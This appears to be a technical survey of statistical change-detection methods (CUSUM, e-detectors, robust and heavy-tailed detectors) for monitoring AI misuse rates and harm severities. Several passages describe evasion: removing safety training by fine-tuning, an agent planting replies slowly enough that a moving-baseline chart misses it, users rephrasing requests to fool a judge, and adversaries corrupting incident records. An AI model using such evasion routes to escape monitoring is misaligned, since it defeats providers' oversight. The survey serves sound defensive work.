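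Richter and colleagues used fine-tuning to remove the safety training from three open models, producing ten altered versions of each. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected nearly 80% of changes even in the altered Llama 3 versions closest to the original, and it needed fewer prompts for versions further from it. When they compared each model with itself, false positives stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts. Because the prompts are fixed, the test can detect a model that has become less safe but not a rise in malicious users.

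Medical prediction models raise a different difficulty, because acting on a prediction changes the outcome. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that warns doctors about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Patients with a high predicted risk are more likely to get antibiotics, so many of them never develop septic shock, and the warning looks wrong. The model's overall error rate among patients who got no extra treatment is misleading too, because most of them had a low predicted risk.

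Feng and colleagues instead compare outcomes among untreated patients with the same predicted risk. They prove that this is valid if, among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. It also works if any remaining bias stays constant over time. Their CUSUM estimates normal performance from an initial period they assume is free of change, and recalculates its threshold as data arrive. They tested it in simulations and on stored hospital data from the COVID-19 pandemic.

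A misuse filter has the same effect on the harm a provider can observe. If it blocks the most suspicious requests, the provider never learns what they would have led to. A stricter filter therefore lowers the observed harm even if users' intentions stay the same. Comparing requests with the same risk score would reduce this problem. Counting harmful requests before the filter acts, as in the running example, mostly avoids it.

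*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) describes a CUSUM that allows the normal rate to differ from case to case. A model forecasts the probability of an event in each case, and its forecasts are well calibrated if events with a forecast of 10% happen about 10% of the time. The score is the log-likelihood ratio between a specified kind of miscalibration and correct calibration. Simulation sets the threshold at each time step so that the chance of a false alarm is the same at every step.

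In simulations designed for an ARL0 of 200, the actual values were between 205 and 234. When Franck and colleagues made the forecasts wrong, the average time to an alarm was between 14 and 43 steps. They also trained a neural network to tell pictures of vehicles from pictures of animals, using training pictures that included no aeroplanes or birds. The chart raised no alarm during 8,000 pictures without flying objects, then raised one after 47 pictures of aeroplanes and birds.

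This was a favourable test because every picture after the change belonged to a new type, whereas new kinds of misuse would normally make up a tiny part of the traffic. The method also depends heavily on the forecasts being right at the start. Franck and colleagues had to recalibrate the network's raw confidence scores, because a chart that used the raw scores rose without limit even when nothing had changed.

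### A reference period that was never normal

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, shows how a decline at the start of monitoring can make a CUSUM chart fail. Three language models each had 30 conversations of 100 turns, in which they had to track things such as budgets and warehouse stock. In the version of the experiment where the models saw the full conversation, their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions did not get harder.

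The monitor had no normal period to learn from, since performance was declining in the conversations meant to define normal performance. When the charts tracked accuracy, most designs had no threshold that met the 5% false-alarm target. Charts of other measures, such as whether a model's reasoning was coherent, detected at most 11% of the planned changes in difficulty.

In a second version, the models received a correct summary of the current state instead of the full conversation, which removed the early collapse. A CUSUM on accuracy still detected only 6 of 18 planned changes with Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. Şenol had tuned the detection rules on a different model, GPT-4o-mini, and they did not transfer to these two. The monitor also needed 40 turns before it could raise an alarm, and one planned change came at turn 34.

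A later design compared each turn with the first 30 and could react sooner. With Llama 3 70B, it detected 14 of 18 changes but raised alarms in 3 of 12 conversations where nothing had changed. A baseline from one model can therefore fail on another even when both do the same task.

Part of the weakness came from watching one conversation at a time. In Şenol's simulations, a single conversation gave an 80% chance of detection within 33 turns only if accuracy dropped by about 50 percentage points. Pooling six conversations reduced the detectable drop to 20 points, and pooling 18 reduced it to 10. A provider that audits 100,000 requests a day already pools far more data, so the short streams matter less for misuse monitoring than the contaminated baselines.

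### Fixed and moving baselines

A provider could try to follow a changing normal rate with a moving baseline, such as the average of the last 30 days. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* used Shewhart charts to test both kinds of baseline on five simulated AI agents that exchanged answers to 50 questions. The correct answers to ten of the questions changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning from one another.

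A chart with a fixed baseline soon raised repeated alarms, because the agents' ordinary learning had moved the system away from its starting point. A moving baseline of 200 steps avoided most of these false alarms. Helm and colleagues then made one agent start giving a planted reply, with a probability that rose to 75%. The chart with the moving baseline easily detected the change when the probability rose over 10 steps. During a rise over 800 steps, the baseline moved too, and the chart mostly stayed within its limits even though the other agents' answers became less accurate.

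The paper also proves that, under its assumptions, an attacker can shift the system by a given amount, up to some limit, while barely raising the chance of an alarm. As the attacker spreads a fixed number of planted replies over a longer period, the change within any baseline window shrinks towards zero. A CUSUM with a moving baseline has the same weakness because each score depends only on the gap between the present and the recent past, while one with a fixed baseline accumulates harmless drift. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both ignore every legitimate change and detect every attacker.

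The slow change could be ordinary for a provider. If misuse doubles steadily over a year, the current rate is only about 3% above the average of the last 30 days. The reference value in the running example is 23% above the baseline, so the chart would almost certainly miss the trend. Comparing the current rate with last year's would reveal it immediately.

If the provider runs both kinds of chart, an alarm from the fixed chart alone suggests a gradual change, which may be harmless, and an alarm from both suggests a sudden one. Helm and colleagues similarly suggest that running a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM together may leave an attacker with fewer ways to avoid detection.

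### Model updates and users who adapt

A new model can change the misuse rate by refusing different requests, attracting new customers or being more useful to people who want to cause harm. Anthropic reported that when it released a new model during a campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax to copy Claude's abilities, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A baseline from the old model might therefore be out of date by the next day.

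The simplest solution is to collect a new baseline after every update. This makes the chart valid again for the new conditions, but a provider that releases an update every 60 days and needs 30 days of baseline data has no properly calibrated chart half the time. Also, if the update itself made misuse more common, the new baseline will include the higher rate, so the chart will never signal that increase.

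A fixed audit set partly covers the second gap. The provider gives the same prompts to the old and new models before release, as Richter and colleagues do, to see whether the new model is more willing to help with harmful requests. An audit set can't show whether the update will attract different users. It also becomes less useful if attackers adopt methods it doesn't contain or if developers train the model on its prompts.

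Risk adjustment deals with changes in the mix of users. Suppose 0.05% of requests from free accounts and 0.005% of requests from business accounts are harmful, and a third of all requests come from free accounts. The overall rate is then 0.02%, or 20 in a sample of 100,000. If free accounts grow to half of all requests, the expected count rises to 27.5, which is above the reference value, and the ordinary chart will raise an alarm within about a week. A risk-adjusted chart recalculates the expected count from the new mix, so it raises an alarm only if misuse rises within a group.

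The provider has to choose carefully what to adjust for. New accounts may have a higher misuse rate than old ones, but a chart that adjusts for account age will treat a wave of new malicious accounts as normal. Adjustment is safer for things misusers don't control, such as the day of the week, than for things they change to avoid detection.

The hardest case is users who learn to phrase harmful requests so that the judge no longer flags them. The measured misuse rate then falls, and neither a new baseline nor risk adjustment will correct it. The provider would need people to review a random sample of the requests that the judge passed. If 0.02% of requests were harmful, 10,000 reviews would find only about two of them even if the judge missed every one, so random review could reveal a widespread failure but would be very slow to detect a small one. Reviewers could find more by concentrating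 on requests that the judge scored as borderline, but they would then miss users who had learned to make their requests look completely harmless.

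## Which changes to the chart restore a guarantee, and what do they cost?

A provider can restore a false-alarm guarantee in several ways, but none works for every possible distribution of harm, because of a result that R. R. Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved in 1956. If a test of a mean gives false positives at most 5% of the time for every distribution with a finite mean, its chance of detecting a real difference is also at most 5%, however large the difference. This happens because a value that occurs once in a billion observations can move the mean by any amount if it is large enough, yet a sample of ordinary size will almost never contain it.

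Severities cannot be negative, so rare extremes can raise the mean but not lower it. A chart can therefore keep false alarms rare with no assumption about the tail except a limit on the normal mean, but it can't be guaranteed to detect every rise in the mean. In the earlier Pareto example, incidents cost $458,000 on average. If one incident in 1,000 starts to cost $1 billion, the mean more than triples, but a run of 100 incidents has a 90% chance of including none of the new ones. Every repair therefore adds an assumption or monitors something other than the mean.

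### Capping severities

The simplest way to restore the guarantee is to cap each severity before adding it to the chart. A capped score has a positive exponent θ, so the bound ARL0 ≥ exp(θh) holds again. The cap must be fairly low, since a cap of 1,000 standard deviations left an exponent too small to be useful.

The table shows how a cap affects the Pareto chart when every incident becomes about 3.2 times as costly, which raises the mean from $458,000 to $1.46 million. Each chart has a reference value midway between its means before and after the change, and a threshold that gives an ARL0 of about 20,000 incidents or more. The first row uses the one-jump approximation and the others use the exponential bound.

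| Cap | Incidents above the cap | Threshold | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $26 million | 50 incidents |
| $10 million | 1 in 2,500 | $15 million | 31 incidents |
| $2 million | 1 in 86 | $3.2 million | 8 incidents |

The $2 million cap lowers the normal mean by only 5%, to $437,000, but it lowers the standard deviation from $1 million to about $295,000. The provider can therefore estimate the capped mean with about a twelfth of the data it would need for the uncapped mean. The capped mean also stays finite when the tail index is below 1. The provider still needs the distribution of severities below the cap to calculate the exponent, but most of its data fall in that range.

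The chart cannot detect a change in the size of incidents that are already above the cap. If every incident above $2 million becomes ten times as costly, the mean rises from $458,000 to about $859,000, but the capped data do not change. A change in how often such incidents occur is nearly as hard to detect. If their share doubles from 1.2% to 2.3%, the capped mean rises by only about $18,000, far too little to make the total drift upwards.

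In 1982, James Lucas and Ronald Crosier proposed a robust CUSUM that ignores a single outlier but raises an alarm after two in a row. With the outlier limit at $2 million, two consecutive outliers occur by chance about once in 7,450 incidents, so ARL0 cannot exceed that figure however high the CUSUM threshold is. The rule suits a factory where a lone outlier usually means a faulty measurement. For AI misuse, it would discard a confirmed $1 billion incident if the next incident was ordinary.

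### Likelihood ratios with a limit

The chart can also cap the likelihood ratio. In 1965 the statistician Peter Huber studied how to test one distribution against another when a small fraction ε of the data may come from any distribution. His test uses a lower and an upper limit that depend on ε, and replaces any likelihood ratio outside them with the nearer limit.

Huber proved that this test has the best worst-case error rates, but did not show how to set its threshold for a chosen false-positive rate. Saha and Ramdas (2024) provide a version with such a threshold in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, and suggest using it to build change detectors. Their guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses each corrupted observation after seeing all the earlier data.

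The guarantee survives because the limited ratio still averages at most one in the worst case. Take the earlier chart for a fall in the tail index from 2.5 to 1.5, and allow 1% of incidents to be arbitrary. Huber's formulas give limits of 0.67 and 3.2, so all incidents more than 5.3 times as severe as the smallest get the same score. On clean in-control data the limited ratio averages 0.978. The worst an adversary can do is to make every corrupted incident score 3.2, which gives an average of

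0.99 × 0.978 + 0.01 × 3.2 ≈ 1.

The usual proof then applies, and a threshold of ln 1,000 again guarantees an ARL0 of at least 1,000 incidents. The delay grows from about 44 incidents to about 62.

For Huber's test, Saha and Ramdas require the corruption level ε to be less than half the distance between the normal and post-change distributions. Otherwise, corrupted normal data could look the same as corrupted post-change data. The distance here is 0.186, so ε must be below 9.3%.

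A small tolerance does not protect against a wrong tail index. If the true in-control index is 2.1 instead of 2.5, the two distributions differ by 6.4%, far more than the 1% tolerance. A tolerance of 6.4% would cover the error, but it is so close to the limit that detection would be very slow. The method also treats a real change that affects fewer than 1% of incidents as corruption, even though those may be the misuse incidents that matter most.

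### E-detectors

An e-detector needs no complete model of normal data. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, define it as a nonnegative statistic M that satisfies

mean of M(τ) ≤ mean of τ

for every stopping time τ (tau) when the stream is in control. A stopping time is any rule for stopping that uses only the data so far. The inequality must hold for every distribution that the analyst counts as normal.

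Suppose the chart raises an alarm at time N, when M first reaches 1/α. M(N) is then at least 1/α, so

1/α ≤ mean of M(N) ≤ mean of N = ARL0.

The argument doesn't require independent observations, a particular distribution or a high threshold.

To build an e-detector, the analyst turns each observation into a nonnegative number L whose in-control mean, given the past, is at most one. A correct likelihood ratio qualifies, as do many other quantities. The Shiryaev-Roberts sum uses L in place of the likelihood ratio, and the CUSUM version uses ln L as its score. At the same threshold, the Shiryaev-Roberts version always raises an alarm at least as early as the CUSUM version. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend it when the provider knows too little about normal data to calculate a lower threshold for CUSUM.

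For observations between 0 and 1 whose normal mean is at most m, one choice is

L = 1 + λ(x/m − 1),

where λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1. A gambler would read this as staking a share λ of the available money on x being higher than m. If the mean of x is at most m, the bet isn't profitable on average. Since L is nonnegative for any x of zero or more, the false-alarm guarantee doesn't need the upper limit of 1, and the same formula works for severities.

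In the Pareto example, the provider would set m to $458,000 and might choose λ = 1/2. A threshold of 20,000 then guarantees an ARL0 of at least 20,000 incidents for any severity distribution whose mean, given past incidents, never exceeds m. If every incident becomes 3.2 times as costly, this chart takes about 16 incidents to signal, compared with about 50 for the chart of raw severities.

This chart still can't detect every rise in the mean. If one incident in 1,000 costs $1 billion, each $1 billion incident adds about 7.0 to the logarithm of M, which has to reach 9.9 to trigger an alarm. The logarithm then falls back to near zero after about 130 ordinary incidents, long before the next $1 billion incident is likely. The method also requires mean severity to be finite under normal conditions, so if the tail index is 1 or below, the provider must cap the severities first.

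The same formula also gives a guarantee when harmful requests arrive in bursts. Suppose the daily count normally averages 20 with a variance of 120, the case in which the Poisson chart gave a false alarm about every 16 days. With m = 20, λ = 0.9 and a threshold of 1,000, the e-detector guarantees an ARL0 of at least 1,000 days, whatever the distribution of burst sizes within a day. It detects a rise to 30 in about 28 days. A chart that uses the correct negative binomial likelihood takes 21 days, but it requires knowing that distribution.

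The condition on the mean must hold for each day given the days before it. A script that runs for a week violates it, because after the first day the next day's expected count is above 20. The condition also fails if the provider underestimates the normal mean, so the provider still needs a margin for baseline error.

The guarantee only requires the normal rate to be at most m, so the rate can fluctuate below m without causing extra false alarms, but those fluctuations slow detection. Suppose counts average 24 on weekdays and 10 at weekends. A Poisson chart that uses 24 as the limit for every day takes about 10 days to detect a 50% rise in misuse. With a separate limit for weekends, it takes about three days.

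Shin and colleagues tested the bounded method on eight seasons of basketball results for the Cleveland Cavaliers. They assumed that no game's margin exceeded 80 points, and counted an average margin of −1 or lower as normal. They set the threshold to guarantee at least 1,000 games between false alarms, which is about 12 seasons. The Shiryaev-Roberts version raised an alarm on 10 March 2015, during LeBron James's first season back with the team, and the CUSUM version raised one in February 2016.

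They also compared e-detectors with the best possible chart in simulations where the probability of a "yes" rose from 0.5 to 0.6. A CUSUM given both probabilities had a worst average delay of 91 observations. A chart that searched over possible sizes of rise had a worst average delay of 124, even with an exactly calibrated threshold. The Shiryaev-Roberts e-detector was given only a range for the new probability, 0.51 to 0.99, and used the general threshold without calibration. It was often faster than the CUSUM when the change came late, but the CUSUM had the smallest worst-case delay.

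The e-detector averaged several versions with different values of λ to cover a range of possible rises. An average of e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the guarantee holds without correction. Taking the largest value instead would generally lose the guarantee.

### When nobody knows the normal level

*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* removes the need to specify m. For each distribution that might be normal, the chart calculates a Shiryaev-Roberts sum of the evidence against it. The chart's statistic, M, is the smallest of these sums, so the chart raises an alarm only when there is strong evidence against every one of these distributions. M can't exceed the sum for the true distribution, so the ARL0 guarantee holds.

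This chart never fixes a baseline estimate, so it avoids the problem of an unlucky one. It also detects falls as well as rises. But the analyst has to choose a class of possible distributions, such as all distributions of values between 0 and 1.

The chart's baseline can come only from data before the change, so misuse that is already high on the first day will look normal. The paper's results on delay assume that the quiet period is long compared with the logarithm of the threshold. The bounded version also treats any lasting shift in the mean as a change, so harmless growth in the normal rate will eventually trigger an alarm. The exact method compares all possible start dates at every step, which takes little computation with one count a day but a lot with millions of requests.

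### Assuming only a finite variance

Other methods limit the variance instead of the range or the sign of the data. One kind of score comes from the mathematician Olivier Catoni's work on estimating means. For an observation x with normal mean μ (mu) and variance at most σ² (sigma squared), let z = λ(x − μ). When z is positive, the score is

ln(1 + z + z²/2) − λ²σ²/2.

When z is negative, the first term becomes −ln(1 − z + z²/2). For either sign of z, the exponential of the first term is at most 1 + z + z²/2, whose in-control mean is at most 1 + λ²σ²/2. That is less than exp(λ²σ²/2), so the exponential of the whole score has an in-control mean of at most one. The score can therefore be used in an e-detector, and a large observation adds only about twice its logarithm.

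In the Pareto example, Catoni's score with λ = 0.7 gives a delay of about 29 incidents for a guaranteed ARL0 of 20,000. The betting score gives a delay of 16 incidents and requires the provider to know less. Unlike Catoni's score, it uses the fact that severities are never negative. Catoni's score is more useful for quantities that can fall far below the mean as well as rise far above it.

The limit on variance is also hard to justify from data. In this example, one incident in 86 costs over $2 million, and these incidents contribute about 81% of the mean squared severity. A provider with a few hundred past incidents has seen only a handful of them. If the tail index is 2 or below, no finite limit is correct.

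Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy (2023), in *Online Heavy-tailed Change-point detection*, also assume a known limit on the variance and a known range for the mean. Their method updates an estimate of the mean after each observation but limits how far any one observation can move it. It then compares the estimates before and after each possible date of change, and raises an alarm when they differ by more than their margins of error.

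The guarantee is that, after each alarm, the probability of another alarm before the next real change is at most δ (delta), which the user chooses. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among all alarms at or below δ. For an operator with limited time to investigate, that may be more useful than a guarantee on ARL0.

They simulated Pareto data with a tail index of 2.01 whose mean changed every 400 observations. They scored each method by summing, over time, the gap between the number of alarms and the number of real changes so far, so lower is better. When the mean moved by one unit, their method scored 296, while a method designed for light tails scored 19,913, mainly because of false alarms. On normally distributed data, which has light tails, their method did much worse than the light-tailed one, scoring 274 against 64.

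These simulations used smaller constants than the proof requires and dropped the limit on the mean's range. The results suggest that the method can work well in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover the simulated version.

### Heavy tails and corrupted data together

Incident records may contain extreme values and also errors, such as a loss entered in the wrong currency or a report invented by an attacker. Tang and colleagues study both problems in a model where each observation comes from an arbitrary distribution with probability up to ε, and from a heavy-tailed distribution otherwise. The mean of the uncorrupted data is constant until the change and then jumps by κ.

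They limit the v-th moment, the average of the v-th power of the distance from the mean. When v = 2, this limits the variance. The table gives their results with κ measured in units of the data's spread. T is the number of observations before the change, and α is the permitted probability of ever raising a false alarm. The boundaries and delays are accurate only up to constants and logarithmic factors.

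| Size of the jump κ | Detection delay is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Below ε^(1−1/v) or 1/√T | No method can guarantee detection |
| From there up to about 1 | ln(T/α) / κ² |
| From 1 to ε^(−1/v) | ln(T/α) / (v ln κ) |
| Above ε^(−1/v) | ln(T/α) / ln(1/ε) |

Heavy tails slow detection mainly for jumps above one unit. Larger jumps in this range are detected barely any faster, because ordinary data also contain large values. For the largest jumps, the delay is determined by data corruption. Even a value far outside the ordinary range could be an error, so the chart needs several such values before it signals.

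Their theorem gives an exact figure for part of the undetectable region. With v = 2 and 1% corruption, no method can be guaranteed to detect a jump smaller than 7% of a standard deviation, however much data it has. An adversary who corrupts 1% of the data could cancel a change of that size, and the corrupted values would be indistinguishable from a legitimate tail about seven standard deviations out. In the Pareto example, 7% of a standard deviation is about $71,000, or 15% of the mean severity. With 10% corruption, the limit rises to 22% of a standard deviation, or nearly half the mean severity.

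A change that comes too early is also undetectable, because Tang and colleagues assume no known normal mean and have to estimate it from the data before the change, much as the non-partitioned e-detector does. Their procedure compares the start of the stream with the most recent observations, using medians for short stretches and an outlier-resistant estimate of the mean for longer ones.

The delay grows with the logarithm of T because Tang and colleagues limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, which is a stricter guarantee than a lower bound on ARL0.

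The tests used streams of 2,400 observations with a jump after the 600th. Ten per cent of observations came from a separate normal distribution, and the rest had either exponential tails or tails so heavy that the variance was barely finite. There were 2,000 simulations for each jump size, with a 20% chance of a false alarm allowed. The smallest jumps produced no more alarms than an unchanged stream. As the jumps grew, the detection delay fell quickly, then more slowly, then levelled off, as the theory predicts.

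With very heavy tails, the procedure detected some jumps well below 22% of a standard deviation. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the simulated corruption was random rather than chosen to hide the change. The simulations also used thresholds calibrated on unchanged streams instead of those in the proof, and their 10% corruption rate was just above the 9% limit of the procedure's guarantee. An operator could calibrate thresholds in the same way, but would again need a good model of normal data.

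The procedure requires ε and a measure of how heavy the tails are as inputs. Overestimating ε keeps false alarms rare but raises the thresholds and slows detection. A provider could estimate ε by having people recheck a random sample of incident records, though it would be harder to estimate how often attackers plant false ones.

### Separate charts for frequency and severity

A provider can also monitor frequency and severity separately. A CUSUM can track how often misuse occurs, using bounded data such as the number of accounts with a harmful request in the daily sample, so heavy-tailed severity doesn't enter its sum. A second rule raises an alarm whenever a single confirmed incident exceeds a severity limit, without adding severities across incidents.

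The combined false-alarm guarantee is simple to calculate. Suppose the frequency chart is an e-detector M1 with threshold A1. The severity rule is an e-detector too. M2 is the number of incidents above the limit so far, divided by the normal daily rate of such incidents, and its threshold A2 is one divided by that rate. When either raises an alarm, M1/A1 + M2/A2 is at least one. Its in-control mean at that moment is at most (1/A1 + 1/A2) times the mean time to the first alarm, so

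combined ARL0 ≥ 1 / (1/A1 + 1/A2).

The limits on the two false-alarm rates therefore add up, even if the streams depend on each other. If each rule alone guarantees at least 2,000 days, together they guarantee at least 1,000.

In the earlier example with bursts, the number of misusing accounts averaged 7.2 a day and the chart was tuned to detect a 50% rise. Doubling its guarantee from 1,000 days to 2,000 raises the threshold from about 17 accounts to 19 and adds about one day to a nine-day delay. If the provider confirms an average of one incident a day and severities follow the example's Pareto distribution, the same change raises the severity rule's limit from $6.4 million to about $9 million.

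The severity limit still depends on the tail, but an error in the tail index matters less here than it did on the likelihood-ratio chart. If the true index is 1.9 instead of 2.1, incidents above $9 million occur about once in 970 days rather than once in 2,000. The provider could also avoid the tail model by setting the limit at the size above which an incident always deserves an investigation. That rule is sensible, but it comes without a calculated false-alarm rate.

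Both rules can miss a general rise in the severity of ordinary incidents. If every incident becomes 3.2 times as costly while the number of misusing accounts stays the same, the frequency chart cannot detect the change. The severity rule raises an alarm only when an incident exceeds $9 million, which takes about 176 days on average after the rise. If all the extra harm comes from incidents below that limit, the severity rule never detects it.

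Adding a CUSUM of severities capped at $2 million largely closes this gap. It detects the general rise in about a week. With three rules, each must guarantee an ARL0 of 3,000 days to keep the combined ARL0 at 1,000 days or more. This increases the frequency chart's delay to about ten days and raises the severity limit to $10.9 million.

Changes in severity between the cap and the limit can still go unnoticed for a long time. If incidents above $2 million double in cost, the capped chart is unaffected, and the severity rule takes about 700 days on average to raise an alarm. In this example, the doubling adds only about 10% to the mean severity. With a heavier tail, incidents between the cap and the limit could account for much more of the total harm.
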